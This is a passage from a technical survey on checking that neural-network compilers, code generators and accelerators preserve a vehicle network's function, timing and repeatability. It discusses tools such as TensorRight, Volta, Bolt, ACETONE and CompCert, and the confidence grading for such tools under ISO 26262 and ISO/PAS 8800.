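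The validator treats addition as an unknown function with a few known properties, such as a + b = b + a, because bit-by-bit formulas for floating-point arithmetic would be slow. If two programs give the same results for every function with those properties, they also give the same results for the chip's real addition, including its rounding. A separate option lets the compiler reorder sums.

The validator confirmed 433 of the 2,467 before-and-after pairs in MLIR's own tests. It also confirmed all seven transformations tested on a small text classifier, but only the first five on two image classifiers, which contained operations it did not support. It found that MLIR simplified x + 0 to x, which is wrong in floating point when x is −0. Its results depend on the solver and, because MLIR had no official formal definition, on the developers' reading of MLIR's documentation.

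Checking each compilation separately repeats a lot of work if the compiler applies the same rewrite rules every time. *TensorRight* (Arora, Lu and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool of the same name that checks the rules themselves. A rule replaces one pattern of operations with another when a stated condition holds, and it should be correct for arrays of any size and number of dimensions.

Testing a rule on simple arrays can be misleading. One side of an example rule keeps the first half of an array, and the other keeps every second element. Both then set to zero every element whose indices are all at least 1. In a one-dimensional array, this leaves only the first element, so the two sides agree. In two dimensions, it leaves the whole first row and first column, and the results differ. Arora and colleagues proved that every rule in their language has a number of dimensions beyond which no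 new kind of counterexample can appear. Their tool calculates this number and uses a solver to check each case up to it.

TensorRight proved 115 of 175 rules from XLA's simplifier, almost all of them in under a second. Its language could not express another 54. It also proved a more general version of a padding rule that XLA's developers had restricted to avoid reasoning about the other cases, according to a comment in the code.

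These proofs don't cover the C++ code that applies the rules, and someone has to translate each rule by hand. The proofs treat array elements as booleans, mathematical integers or real numbers, so they miss errors caused by 8-bit wraparound, like the one in XLA's position list. The language also excludes operations that depend on an array's memory layout.

*Axon* (Kothari, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a compiler that uses a solver while generating kernels for Amazon's Trainium accelerator, to check both its reorderings and its choice of instructions. Amazon's ordinary Neuron compiler then translates the kernels, a step that Axon does not check.

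### GPU kernels

Volta, a tool by Driscoll and colleagues, checks much lower-level code. It compares a simple reference kernel with an optimized version, both written in PTX, the lowest-level language that NVIDIA documents for its GPUs. The comparison doesn't require information about how the optimized kernel was produced from the reference.

A GPU kernel runs hundreds of threads at once, and their relative timing can vary. Volta executes the threads one after another with symbols in place of input values, and switches to the next thread whenever one has to wait for the others. It records which threads read and write each memory location. If one thread writes to a location that another uses, with no synchronization between them, Volta reports a data race. Driscoll and colleagues proved that if no race or deadlock appears in this one schedule, every schedule gives the same symbolic result,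 so Volta doesn't have to check the others.

It then compares the two resulting expressions as functions of real numbers. This is enough to show, for example, that the textbook softmax formula equals the common version that subtracts the largest value first to avoid overflow.

Volta took less than three minutes to prove equivalence in each of 26 benchmarks, which included matrix multiplications, convolutions and attention kernels. Three of these were sanity checks that compared a kernel with itself. People wrote some of the other kernels, and compilers and language models generated the rest. Volta also rejected three kernels from a well-known NVIDIA tutorial because they contained data races.

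Two of Volta's assumptions matter for a vehicle. A GPU divides the output into tiles and assigns each to a block of threads, but Volta checks only the first block and assumes that the others behave the same way, so it could miss an error that affects only tiles at the far edge of an image. The second assumption is that converting between floating-point widths never changes a number, so Volta would probably not catch XLA's missing FP16 conversions. Volta also doesn't support rounding symbolic values to integers, which requantization needs.

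### From compiler to accelerator

Some accelerators perform an entire layer as a single built-in operation. For these, the compiler produces a few commands that set the sizes and addresses and start the hardware. A mistake in one of these settings can make the result wrong even if every earlier transformation was correct.

Gaonkar, He and colleagues (2026) check this step with a framework called Bolt in *Verification of Compiler-to-Accelerator Mappings for Machine Learning Accelerators*. Bolt compares the compiler's description of a layer with the commands sent to the accelerator, using a formal model of how the hardware responds to them. For a linear layer on FlexASR, a speech-recognition accelerator, a few commands trigger 27 loops in the hardware.

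The user first rewrites the compiler's version so that its loops line up with the hardware's, then states which array element corresponds to which hardware buffer at each stage. Bolt combines the two programs into one and uses a solver to prove that the matched values stay equal through every loop. Verifying the linear layer took 29 rewriting steps and 25 hand-written conditions.

| Operation | Accelerator | Largest size proved | Time |
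|---|---|---|---|
| Three kinds of pooling | FlexASR | Real hardware size | 5 to 7 minutes each |
| Linear layer | FlexASR | Reduced size | 5.1 hours |
| Convolution | HLSCNN | Reduced size | 7 minutes |
| Convolution added to earlier results | HLSCNN | Real hardware size | 5.7 hours |

The linear layer exceeded the six-hour limit at its real size, and the convolution exceeded it at an intermediate size. A reduced model has the same loops and memory layout, so checking it should reveal many mistakes, but this doesn't prove anything about the full-sized operation.

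The proofs also assume that the hardware model matches the chip. Gaonkar and colleagues treat arithmetic in the accelerators' special number formats as unknown functions. To compare the two sides, the user applies a rule that replaces real multiplication with the chip's version. The proof therefore shows that the right numbers reach the right multipliers, but not that the products are close to those of real multiplication.

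### When equality over the reals is enough

The main weakness of these checks is how they treat arithmetic. TensorRight and Volta can accept any rewrite that is valid for real numbers, even if it changes the deployed network's outputs. For integer layers, whether the outputs change depends on what happens to the intermediate results.

Take a compiler that adds the example neuron's bias earlier:

(127q₁ − 76q₂) + 6477 becomes (127q₁ + 6477) − 76q₂

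The two expressions are equal for all real numbers. The table shows the neuron's output for two inputs when the chip stores the result of the first bracket in four different ways. The rest of the calculation, including the final division by 152.4, is exact, except that both 16-bit integer versions use a 16-bit accumulator throughout.

| Result of the bracket | (148, 107), bias last | (148, 107), bias first | (255, 255), bias last | (255, 255), bias first |
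|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit integer | 112 | 112 | 128 | 128 |
| 16-bit integer that wraps around | 112 | 112 | 128 | 128 |
| 16-bit integer that clamps | 112 | 112 | 128 | 88 |
| Rounded to FP16 | 112 | 113 | 128 | 128 |

With 32 bits, every addition, subtraction and multiplication gives exactly the same result as real arithmetic. Results that are equal over the reals are therefore equal in every bit.

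The wrapping register also gives the right answer. At (255, 255), the new bracket is 38,862, too large for a signed 16-bit register, so it wraps to −26,674. Subtracting 19,380 makes it wrap again, to the correct 19,482. This always works for expressions that use only addition, subtraction and multiplication by whole numbers, as long as every register has the same width and the final result fits.

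A clamping register holds 32,767 instead of 38,862 and permanently loses the excess, so the sum ends up at 13,387 and the output falls from 128 to 88. Rounding causes a smaller error at the other input. FP16 represents the original bracket of 10,664 exactly but rounds the new one from 25,273 to 25,280. This raises the value before the final rounding from 112.47 to 112.52, so the output becomes 113 instead of 112.

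Each fault appears at only one of the two inputs, so testing only the other input would miss it. A checker that represents clamps as minimum and maximum operations can find the clamping error, but it must also model rounding to find the FP16 error.

An engineer can use a real-number checker for the part of an integer layer from the input integers to the accumulator, after proving that no intermediate result overflows. This proof has to use the compiled program's order of operations, because reordering can make intermediate results larger. Requantization needs a separate exact check, such as a bit-vector query or a test of every possible accumulator value. If the compiler moves an operation across the requantization step, the exact check has to cover that operation too.

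Requiring bit-identical output from floating-point layers would rule out most useful optimizations. Driscoll and colleagues note that optimized GPU kernels almost never match their reference bit for bit, because they divide sums among threads. A proof that two kernels compute the same sum of products in real arithmetic is still useful when combined with error bounds. If each kernel's output is proved to stay within some distance of that real-valued sum, the two outputs can differ by at most the total of those distances.

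The any-order bound described earlier works here if the optimization only reorders the additions, but it doesn't cover every rewrite that Axon accepts. For instance, Axon can scale each row of a matrix after a matrix multiplication instead of before it. This changes the products being added, so the new version needs its own bound.

### Stages that remain unchecked

Even if an engineer could use all of these tools on one network, there would be gaps between them.

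| Stage | Formal check | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Training program to network file | None of these tools | Errors in the file itself |
| Graph rewrites | TensorRight | Rules it can't express, and the code that applies them |
| Graph to loops and memory | MLIR validator | Unsupported operations and other compilers |
| Optimized kernel code | Volta, for PTX | Integer rounding and the other thread blocks |
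| PTX to machine instructions | None of these tools | The whole stage |
| Commands to a fixed-function accelerator | Bolt | Arithmetic, and hardware without a formal model |

The gaps are largest in the compilation stages closest to the chip, where Google also found the most errors. For example, checking the optimized graph would not have found the missing FP16 conversions.

Translation validation begins with formulas for the programs before and after a transformation, but a closed vendor compiler may not expose those programs. With TensorRT, the engineer has the network file and a binary plan, but not the intermediate programs or an official definition of the GPU's machine instructions. Volta could help only if NVIDIA supplied the PTX for the exact kernels in the build and a reference version of each.

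Vendors could make validation much easier without publishing their compilers. In *Translation Validation of Tensor Programming Languages* (Clément, 2022), the compiler for Halide, a language for array programs, adds notes to its output that link each assignment to the original definition. With these notes, the validator could handle complete Halide benchmarks. A vehicle compiler could export similar notes with its intermediate programs, and a customer or independent assessor could check them for each release.

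Without that access, an engineer can only test all the closed stages at once, by comparing the release binary with the reference definition. If a layer is too large to test exhaustively, concluding that the compiler preserved the network's function also requires trusting the vendor.

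## Generating predictable code and justifying trust in the tools

Engineers who can't inspect a compiler can sometimes avoid using it by generating C code simple enough for a person to review. The method comes from aviation, where developers have to trace a program back to its specification and calculate a limit on its running time. The best-documented example is ACETONE, a code generator from the French aerospace laboratory ONERA and its partners. *ACETONE* (De Albuquerque Silva, Carle and colleagues, 2022) introduced it for feed-forward networks.

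### Code that a reviewer can follow

Here is what such code could look like for the integer version of the example neuron, with the 32-bit multiplier and shift given earlier:

```c
static const int8_t w[2] = {127, -76};

uint8_t neuron(const uint8_t x[2]) {
    int32_t acc = 6477;                    /* bias */
    for (int i = 0; i < 2; ++i)
        acc += w[i] * x[i];
    if (acc < 0) acc = 0;                  /* ReLU */
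    uint64_t q = ((uint64_t)acc * 1803660807u + (1ull << 37)) >> 38;
    return q > 255 ? 255 : (uint8_t)q;
}
```

Every constant comes from the reference definition, so a reviewer can match each line to a step. The loop always runs twice, and the program never allocates memory dynamically. The code applies ReLU before the right shift because C lets each compiler decide how to right-shift a negative number.

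ACETONE generates C code for whole networks. It reads an ONNX file or a similar description, sorts the layers so that each one follows the layers that feed it, and fills in a C template for each. *Extension of ACETONE C code generator for multi-core architectures* (Aït-Aïssa, Carle and colleagues, 2026) shows the code for a small image classifier, which is a single function with one block of code per layer, statically allocated arrays, and short loops that copy each layer's output to the next layer's input. The algorithm for each layer is fixed once the C code is generated, so nothing selects a kernel in the vehicle. According to ISAE-SUPAERO, the doctoral thesis behind ACETONE starts by defining each layer as a mathematical function, which gives reviewers a specification to trace the code to.

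ACETONE's generated code is readable but could still be wrong, because its developers have not proved the generator correct. They aim for outputs that match the training framework's up to numerical error, which is weaker than bit-exact agreement. The published examples also use floating-point arrays. However, the C code shows the order of every addition, which a floating-point proof needs and which a closed compiler does not expose. For a small layer, an engineer could also give the C code to one of the software verifiers that Manino and colleagues tested.

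### Deadlines

At 30 meters per second, a car travels 3 meters in 100 milliseconds. If the network detects a pedestrian correctly but 100 milliseconds late, the braking system may already have acted on the previous result. A correct output that arrives late is therefore still a failure, and a robustness proof doesn't cover timing. *Designing Neural Networks for Real-Time Systems* (2020) describes a model racing car whose controller has to produce an output every 100 milliseconds. Floating-point execution times were so hard to predict that the developers could guarantee this deadline only by using a particular software library.

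The worst-case execution time (WCET) of a program is the longest it can take for any permitted input and any starting state of the hardware. Measurements give only a lower bound on it, because a run that wasn't measured could be slower. When Aït-Aïssa and colleagues timed one layer ten times, nine runs took about 500,000 cycles and one took about twice as long.

A static analysis tool calculates an upper limit on execution time without running the program. It finds the possible paths through the code, uses a model of the processor to set a maximum time for each piece, and adds up the times along the slowest path. It needs a limit on how many times each loop can repeat, which is obvious in code like the neuron's.

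Memory is harder, because the same read can be fast or slow depending on whether the value is already in the cache, a small fast memory near the processor. If a read takes 4 cycles from the cache and 100 from main memory, a tool that doesn't model the cache has to allow 100,000 cycles for reading 1,000 weights. If the weights are FP32 and lie next to each other, one 64-byte cache line holds 16 of them. A tool that can prove only 63 reads miss the cache can lower the limit to 10,048 cycles.

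### Timing results for ACETONE

Aït-Aïssa and colleagues used the static analysis tool OTAWA to analyze a larger network, based on the GoogLeNet image classifier. They also extended ACETONE to split a network over several processor cores, using a schedule fixed in advance. The table gives cycle counts in millions.

| Part of the network | OTAWA limit | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 8,160 | 692 |
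| Second convolution | 15,900 | 1,450 |
| Branching part, one core | 4,810 | 272 |
| Branching part, four cores | 2,600 | 186 |
| Whole network, one core | 29,000 | 2,420 |
| Whole network, four cores | 26,800 | 2,220 |

The two columns are for different processors. The team ran the code on Cortex-A15 cores, but OTAWA has no model of them, so the team analyzed a version compiled for a simpler ARM chip. The Cortex-A15 therefore has no proved limit on execution time, and the ratio between the columns doesn't show how loose OTAWA's limits are.

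Using four cores saves only 8% because the two large convolutions have no parallel branches. Each core computes both of them, which avoids passing data between cores. The measured 8% is hard to reconcile with the measurements for individual layers, which show a saving of 86 million cycles in the branching part, less than 4% of the total, and almost no change elsewhere.

Using several cores also makes the limit less certain, because cores that share memory slow each other down. Reading the input took more than three times as long with four cores as with one. Aït-Aïssa and colleagues leave this interference out of their analysis and assume a safety margin covers it.

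### Making predictable code faster

A convolution can be rewritten as a large matrix multiplication, which runs much faster if the program works on blocks that fit in the cache. De Albuquerque Silva, Carle and colleagues (2024), in *A Predictable SIMD Library for GEMM Routines*, chose the blocks so that they could also predict the cache misses. (SIMD instructions process several numbers at once, and GEMM is the usual name for general matrix multiplication.)

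One of their rules is to pad each matrix row to an odd number of cache lines. The Cortex-A15's data cache has 256 sets with room for two lines each, and a line's address determines its set. If each row takes up 64 lines, a program that reads down a column uses only four sets, so new lines soon push out ones it still needs. With 65-line rows, it goes through all 256 sets before returning to the first.

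De Albuquerque Silva and colleagues report in their conference slides that the resulting formulas overestimate cache misses by at most 0.03% for the steps that copy the matrices into blocks. For the main multiplication, the overestimate averages 5% and can reach 13% when the blocks are small. The formulas cover only the first level of cache. The second level replaces lines at random, and the team left both that level and the WCET calculation for later work.

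### What CompCert's theorem covers

Readable C code still has to pass through a C compiler. CompCert is a C compiler whose developers proved its main part correct with the proof assistant Rocq. They proved that if CompCert produces assembly code from a C program without reporting an error, the observable behavior of that code "improves on one of the allowed observable behaviors" of the program. Under this guarantee, if the C program does something the language leaves undefined, such as reading past the end of an array, the compiled code may then do anything. The engineer therefore has to show separately that the program never has undefined behavior, which is fairly easy with fixed loops and static arrays.

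Observable behavior includes inputs, outputs and whether the program ends normally, but not execution time or memory use, so a WCET analysis has to examine the compiled program. The theorem does not cover CompCert's parsing and initial simplification of the C text, or the external assembler and linker that build the executable. AbsInt sells Valex, a tool that checks the assembly and linking for each build.

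Testing also provides good evidence that CompCert compiles correctly. Yang and colleagues tested compilers with randomly generated C programs and found wrong-code errors in every compiler they tried except CompCert. They found none in the version of CompCert then under development after about six years of processor time.

CompCert's main limitation for neural networks in vehicles is the range of hardware it supports. It generates code for PowerPC, 32-bit and 64-bit ARM, x86 and RISC-V processors, and Verimag's *CompCert* adds Kalray's KVX processor. Neither version generates code for GPUs or fixed-function neural-network accelerators. The theorem also covers only part of the fast matrix library above, because the library contains hand-written assembly code.

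### Verified tensor compilers

CompCert starts from finished loops, so it can't show that the loops compute the right layer. *A Verified Approach to High-Performance Tensor-Program Optimization* (Liu, 2026) supplies that proof for ATL, a small language of array operations. A programmer writes the calculation as a formula and reorganizes it with rewrites that Rocq has checked. A verified compiler then turns the result into C loops. Liu proves that if the formula evaluates to an array and memory of the right size is available, the loops store exactly that array's values in the right places.

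*A Verified Compiler for a Functional Tensor Language* (Liu, Bernstein and colleagues, 2024) reports that work on the proof revealed an error in the compiler's original published design. The error involved an operation that removes elements from an array. To drop the first two of five elements, the compiler produced a loop that wrote element i to position i − 2, so the first two writes were to positions before the start of the array. The corrected version allows such an operation only if the removed elements are padding that the program never writes.

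The theorem treats array elements as real numbers, so it does not cover the rounding that can occur when the generated code stores them as FP32. This matters less for integer layers, because FP32 represents every whole number up to 2^24 exactly. A sum of up to 514 of the largest 8-bit products is therefore exact in any order of addition, though requantization still needs its own proof.

ATL's compiler produces C code for ordinary processors. Liu also proves properties of CuTe, NVIDIA's system for describing how arrays are laid out in GPU memory, but these proofs do not amount to a verified GPU compiler. In aviation research, *Formal description of ML models for unambiguous implementation* (Gauffriau, De Albuquerque Silva and Pagetti, 2023) takes a more modest approach to GPUs. It extends a network file format to also record how the work is divided up, and implements that description in CUDA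 on NVIDIA's Xavier platform. This makes the GPU code traceable but does not prove it correct.

### How much speed predictability costs

Predictable code and verified compilation add little to running time on a given processor core. De Albuquerque Silva and colleagues found that choosing block sizes for predictability slowed their matrix multiplication by 2.54% on average. Code compiled with CompCert runs about 10% slower than code compiled with GCC, a standard compiler, at GCC's first optimization level. The gap is wider for matrix calculations because CompCert doesn't yet optimize loops.

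Early versions of ACETONE were slow mainly because their convolutions were simple. *Certifiable and efficient implementation of machine learning algorithms on avionics systems* (De Albuquerque Silva, Pagetti and colleagues, 2023) reports that rewriting convolutions as matrix multiplications halved the measured time on average, and that the version with blocks and SIMD instructions reduced it by 98%. Simple generated code can even run faster than a general-purpose runtime. *A Compositional Approach Using Keras for Neural Networks in Real-Time Systems* reports that its longest measured times were 62% lower on average than with TensorFlow Lite, though a runtime designed for many kinds of network probably has more overhead on a small one.

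The large slowdown comes from giving up the accelerator. At one billion cycles per second, the GoogLeNet-style network would take 2.4 seconds per image on one core, while a camera that delivers 30 images per second leaves 33 milliseconds for each. Even a core that completed four FP32 multiplications and four additions per cycle would perform 8 billion operations per second at that speed, while NVIDIA rates Thor at up to 1,000 trillion in INT8. The number formats differ, and peak ratings overstate every chip's practical speed, but careful C programming will not close a gap that large.

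Aït-Aïssa and colleagues chose processor cores because they consider aviation "not yet ready to embed dedicated accelerators". Carmakers already depend on accelerators for camera networks, so predictable C code is more realistic for small networks, such as a controller, a plausibility check or a monitor for a larger network.

### How ISO 26262 grades confidence in a tool

For the main camera network, then, the engineer usually has to use the vendor's compiler and justify trusting it. Under Part 8 of ISO 26262, engineers do this by assessing the tool impact (TI) and tool error detection (TD) for each use of a tool. TI is whether a malfunction could introduce an error into a safety-related product or fail to detect one. TD is how confident the engineers are that the development process would prevent or catch the malfunction. Together, TI and TD determine the tool confidence level (TCL).

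| | High confidence (TD1) | Medium confidence (TD2) | Lower or unknown (TD3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No possible impact (TI1) | TCL1 | TCL1 | TCL1 |
| Possible impact (TI2) | TCL1 | TCL2 | TCL3 |

The names are slightly misleading because TCL3 requires the most evidence. A tool at TCL1 needs no qualification. For TCL2 and TCL3, the standard offers four methods: a record of successful use, an assessment of the vendor's development process, validation by testing, and development to a safety standard. It favors the last two for TCL3 at ASIL C and D, and for TCL2 at ASIL D.

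The grade applies to a particular use of a tool, so the same compiler can get different grades in two projects. Here is a plausible grading for the three kinds of tool in this process, though an assessor could disagree.

| Tool | Dangerous error | With ordinary testing | Independent check | With the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantizer | Wrong scale, weight or bias | TCL2 or TCL3 | Proof about the integers in the build | TCL1 for the proved requirements |
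| Compiler | Program computes another function | TCL2 or TCL3 | Translation validation, or a test of every input | TCL1 |
| Verifier | Proof of a false property | TCL3 | Separate program that checks the proof | TCL1 |

If the quantizer leaves out the example neuron's bias, the accumulator holds 10,664 instead of 17,141 at the input (148, 107), and the output falls from 112 to 70, below the required 107. A verifier that reads the integers from the build finds this counterexample without information about the quantizer, but it would miss an error that affects only inputs outside the verified regions. An error bound between the trained network and the stored integers gives wider protection, because a badly wrong weight or bias makes the bound noticeably larger.

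Comparing outputs on sample images probably justifies at most medium confidence in the compiler, given how many bugs that produced wrong numbers Google found in a heavily tested compiler. Translation validation would justify more, if the vendor provided the intermediate programs. CompCert (2025) describes a version of CompCert that uses this approach internally. After assigning variables to processor registers, it checks each result, so the proof covers the checker and not the complicated code that finds the assignment.

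A verifier adds no code to the vehicle, but it can still have an impact by failing to detect an error. Ordinary testing is unlikely to expose a false proof, because the proof is meant to cover inputs that nobody tests. If the verifier can't produce a proof for a separate checker, a second verifier with a different solver gives some protection, provided the two don't share the same encoding mistake.

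The checker could also fail to detect an error, so the argument can become circular. Relying on it is still reasonable because harm now requires both the tool and the checker to fail on the same case, and because a checker can be much smaller than the tool it checks. The engineer can also plant known errors, such as a changed weight or a wrong rounding rule, and confirm that the checker reports them. The reference definition must be independent of the build, because if both take their scales from the same faulty converter, they will agree even though both are wrong.

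### Clause 15 of ISO/PAS 8800

Clause 15 of ISO/PAS 8800 is about five pages long and, according to its title, covers confidence in using AI development frameworks and software tools for developing AI models. After the objectives, prerequisites and general requirements, its subclauses deal with confidence in AI development frameworks, confidence in tools that support the AI safety life cycle, and principles for training and evaluating models from data.

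The headings suggest that a training framework such as PyTorch falls under the first of these subclauses and a verifier under the second. The place of an inference compiler is less clear. The clause's title mentions only model development, but a tool that turns the model into vehicle software plausibly supports the life cycle too. Since ISO describes the document as tailoring or extending ISO 26262, it is safest to grade the compiler under Part 8 as well. According to the introduction, AI is too varied and changes too quickly for the document to set detailed requirements for processes or products. The document therefore concentrates on principles for building a safety argument for each project, and is unlikely to list approved quantizers.

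### Certificates for vendors' runtimes

The inference runtime runs in the car, so ISO 26262 treats it as part of the product's software. The compiler that builds the engine on a server is a development tool. A certificate for one therefore doesn't automatically cover the other.

Such certificates typically name the product and version, the standard, and the highest ASIL for which the assessor considers the product suitable. They also refer to a report and a safety manual, whose conditions the customer must meet. These conditions may restrict the chip, the operating system, the layers, or how the application checks for errors. Before relying on a certificate, the engineer should confirm that it covers the exact version in the vehicle, both the compiler and the runtime, and every layer and number format in the build.

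A certificate of this kind is evidence that the vendor developed the software carefully. It normally covers the product in general and not a particular customer's network, so it can't show that the engine built from that network matches the reference definition or meets the vehicle's deadline. The customer still has to provide evidence for both.

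## Getting the same result on every run of the accelerator

A test of the release binary is useful only if the binary gives the same output for the same input in the car. Accelerators don't guarantee this by default. *God Does Not Play Dice* distinguishes several kinds of variation in GPU kernels, and engineers can use a similar division for a vehicle's inference engine.

| What differs | Usual cause | Remedy |
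|---|---|---|
| Two runs of one engine | Threads add to a shared total in the order they finish | Kernels with a fixed order |
| The batch around an image | Another kernel, or another way of splitting the sum | A fixed batch size |
| Two builds of one network | Timing noise leads the compiler to other kernels | Keep the binary and record the choices |
| Two chips or software versions | Other instructions, kernels and rounding | Retest each combination |

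### How one formula gives several answers

In floating point, the output depends on where the chip rounds. Here is the example neuron at (0.6, 0.4) in FP16, with every weight, input and result rounded to the nearest FP16 number except where noted in the row.

| Calculation | Output |
|---|---|
| (0.5 x₁ − 0.3 x₂) + 0.1 | 0.28003 |
| (0.5 x₁ + 0.1) − 0.3 x₂ | 0.27979 |
| (0.5 x₁ + 0.1) − 0.3 x₂, with fused multiply-add | 0.28003 |
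| Any order, summed in FP32, with only the total rounded to FP16 | 0.28003 |

The second row differs from the first only in the order of addition. The third uses the second row's order but doesn't round the products before adding them, and the fourth uses mixed precision. All four are valid implementations of the same layer. With a detection threshold of 0.28 stored in FP32, the neuron detects a pedestrian in every row except the second.

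### Between runs of one engine

A GPU splits a long sum among many threads and then combines their partial sums. If the kernel combines them in a fixed order, the result is the same every time. Some kernels instead use atomic additions, where each thread adds its partial sum to a shared total as soon as it finishes, so the order depends on scheduling and memory traffic.

*Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications* (Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues, 2024) tested PyTorch functions by running each one 10,000 times on an NVIDIA H100, a data-center GPU. Only a few functions gave results that varied between runs. The average relative difference reached 5 × 10^−6 for a function that adds values at listed positions, and 4.5 × 10^−6 for two-dimensional transposed convolution, which some image-segmentation networks use to enlarge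 their outputs.

Avoiding atomic additions can add little or no run time. For a plain sum, the best fixed-order version was 0.2% slower than the fastest atomic one on one NVIDIA GPU, 4.5% slower on another, and slightly faster on an AMD GPU. But PyTorch's repeatable version of the function that adds at listed positions took 161 microseconds, compared with 13 for the non-repeatable version. The paper also recommends hardware that fixes its schedule in advance, such as Groq's accelerator, though some of the paper's authors worked for a Groq company.

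*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports that two widely used language-model libraries gave repeatable results on NVIDIA GPUs unless a kernel used atomic additions. These additions are now uncommon when large language models run, according to *God Does Not Play Dice* (2026). Neural networks in vehicles run on other software, but according to NVIDIA's *How TensorRT Works*, a finished TensorRT engine also gives the same output for the same input in the same runtime environment, with two exceptions.

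One exception is a layer that fills an array with random numbers, which a vehicle network can usually do without. The other is the scatter layer, which writes values to listed positions. If two values have the same position, TensorRT may keep either one. This could happen in a lidar network that writes features into a map grid, when two features fall in the same cell. The two values may be completely different, and integer arithmetic doesn't prevent the problem because rounding doesn't cause it. The engineer has to show that the positions are always distinct or combine values that share a position before the scatter layer.

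Custom layers need separate checks. The forum post *TensorRT Custom Plugin Produces Non-Deterministic Results with Identical Inputs Across 20 Iterations* (505010579) describes two custom plugins whose outputs sometimes passed and sometimes failed a comparison with a tolerance of 0.01. That tolerance is far larger than the variation measured on the H100, so a programming error more likely explains the failures than reordered additions do.

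### Why repeated runs can miss the problem

In *Robustness of deep learning classification to adversarial input on GPUs*, Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues (2025) tested a linear classifier with 1,000 inputs at points on the boundary between two classes, where the exact score is 0. Over 1,000 identical runs in double precision, changes in the order of addition moved the computed score by up to 0.9 × 10^−9 in either direction. When they tried different orders systematically, it moved by up to 3 × 10^−9. Some wrong classifications appeared only once in a thousand runs.

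Other workloads on the GPU also affect the order in which operations run. Shanmugavelu and colleagues ran matrix multiplications of a chosen size in the background, which pushed inputs near the decision boundary into a class they had selected at least 82.7% of the time. A vehicle GPU often runs several networks at once, so a repeatability test on an otherwise idle chip may be too easy to pass.

They also tested graph neural networks, which classify items using the links between them and rely heavily on atomic additions in PyTorch. They report that ignoring the order of these additions can overstate robustness by up to 4.6%. In the case they cite, a background workload reduced the average number of correct answers from 316 to 303 out of 500, a fall of 4.1%. An ordinary camera network without atomic additions would not have this weakness.

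### When the batch changes

A vehicle may process images from several cameras as one batch. NVIDIA warns that an image's result can depend on its position in the batch and on the other images. If one of six cameras fails and the software sends only five images, the results for the working cameras may change slightly.

*Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) measured whether batch size changes the results of matrix multiplications on three NVIDIA GPUs. With NVIDIA's standard library, cuBLAS, the first row's result differed from its single-request result at 11 of the 12 batch sizes tested. The paper's own kernels split the sum in the same way at every batch size, and their results did not change. They were slower than choosing the fastest kernel for each size, which was 5 to 25% faster for small batches on two of the GPUs.

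In a vehicle, the simplest remedy is to keep the batch size fixed and replace a missing image with a blank one. TensorRT also has a build option, called distributive independence, that makes supported layers process every position in a batch identically. This option can slow the engine down and prevents it from using multiple input-size profiles.

### Between builds of the same network

Schlögl, Hofer and Böhme (2023), in *Causes and Effects of Unanticipated Numerical Deviations in Neural Network Inference Frameworks*, ran image classifiers on 75 hardware platforms using TensorFlow. On the GPUs, 39 of 99 outputs varied between runs. The variation came from how TensorFlow chose convolution algorithms, not from atomic additions. TensorFlow timed the available algorithms once at the start of each session and kept the fastest, so random delays affected the choice. In 33 sessions on one GPU, it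 chose six different sequences of algorithms, which produced four different outputs.

TensorRT times kernels during the build, so the same noise affects engines instead of sessions. NVIDIA's *Precision Control* says that repeated builds typically don't give bit-identical results. Training with simulated quantization doesn't necessarily prevent this. In the forum thread *Non-deterministic TensorRT engine building*, a user reports that a detector trained this way gave different results when its engine was rebuilt on the same device.

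Since version 11.0, TensorRT has required the network to specify the number format of every value. This removes one source of variation, but the builder still chooses a kernel for each layer. An engineer can keep those choices the same across builds with an editable timing cache, a file that records them. At the next build, the engineer assigns the same kernels and passes the file back to TensorRT.

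### Between chips and software versions

Schlögl and colleagues found that each of the 64 CPU platforms they tested gave the same output on every run, but that outputs differed between platforms. Depending on the network, the 64 platforms produced between 3 and 16 different outputs. The main causes were the width of the processor's vector instructions, which add several numbers at once, and the number of cores sharing the work. Across all 75 platforms in the study, the same network and input gave up to 26 different outputs.

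Lower precision reduced the number of different outputs, but the platforms still didn't all agree. One network gave nine different outputs on 14 CPU platforms in FP32 and three in FP16, because coarser rounding hid some of the small differences. There was no clear pattern in which platforms agreed.

GPU generations can also differ in how they round, so *EigenAI* (2026) requires a single GPU architecture for exact results. *Hawkeye* (2026) explains that tensor cores, the GPU's matrix-multiplication units, add and round at different points than a simple CPU program does, so a CPU reference has to imitate their arithmetic closely.

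Such differences rarely change the class of an ordinary image. In an example from Schlögl and colleagues, two Intel processors and an AMD processor all classified an image as a shirt, with confidences that differed only in the eighth decimal place. But for an image found by searching near the class boundary, the Intel processors returned "shirt" and the AMD processor returned "coat". BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute, describes specially crafted images that the same network classifies differently depending on whether it uses Intel's or NVIDIA's math library.

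Preprocessing can also start to vary between runs after a software upgrade, and the network's results can then vary even if the inference engine is repeatable. In *Under DriveOS 6.0.8.1 CUDA operations are not completely deterministic*, a user of NVIDIA's Orin vehicle computer reports that a video-processing pipeline gave identical images on every run under DriveOS 5 but not under 6.0.8.1. The user had not found the cause.

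### Why integer sums avoid the ordering problem

Integer addition doesn't round, so the order of the additions doesn't change the result unless a register overflows or clamps. As calculated earlier, a 32-bit accumulator has room for more than 65,000 of the largest 8-bit products. If a layer adds no more than 65,000 products, no partial sum can overflow, in any order. For example, a 3 × 3 convolution over 512 channels adds 4,608 products. Their sum is at most about 150 million, or 7% of the accumulator's range, and the rest is available for the bias.

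Schlögl and colleagues mention earlier work in which conversion to integers reportedly removed all deviations, though they did not test this themselves. The arithmetic supports the claim for the sums, but several other steps can still cause differences:

- **Clamping partway through a sum.** In a 16-bit register that clamps, the order can change the total, as it did when the compiler added the example neuron's bias early. One x86 instruction adds pairs of 8-bit products and clamps the result to 16 bits, so a development PC may disagree with the vehicle's chip.
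- **Floating-point sums in "quantized" networks.** Some kernels store the weights as integers but convert them to floating point before multiplying. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification* traced varying outputs to kernels of this kind, while another kernel gave repeatable results for the same language model.
- **Different rounding between layers.** Two builds may requantize at different places, and two chips may use different multipliers or tie rules.
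- **Ties in post-processing.** An 8-bit score has only 256 possible values, so equal scores are common. If a parallel sort returns them in varying order, a detector that removes overlapping boxes may keep a different box each time.

### What safety engineers need repeatability for

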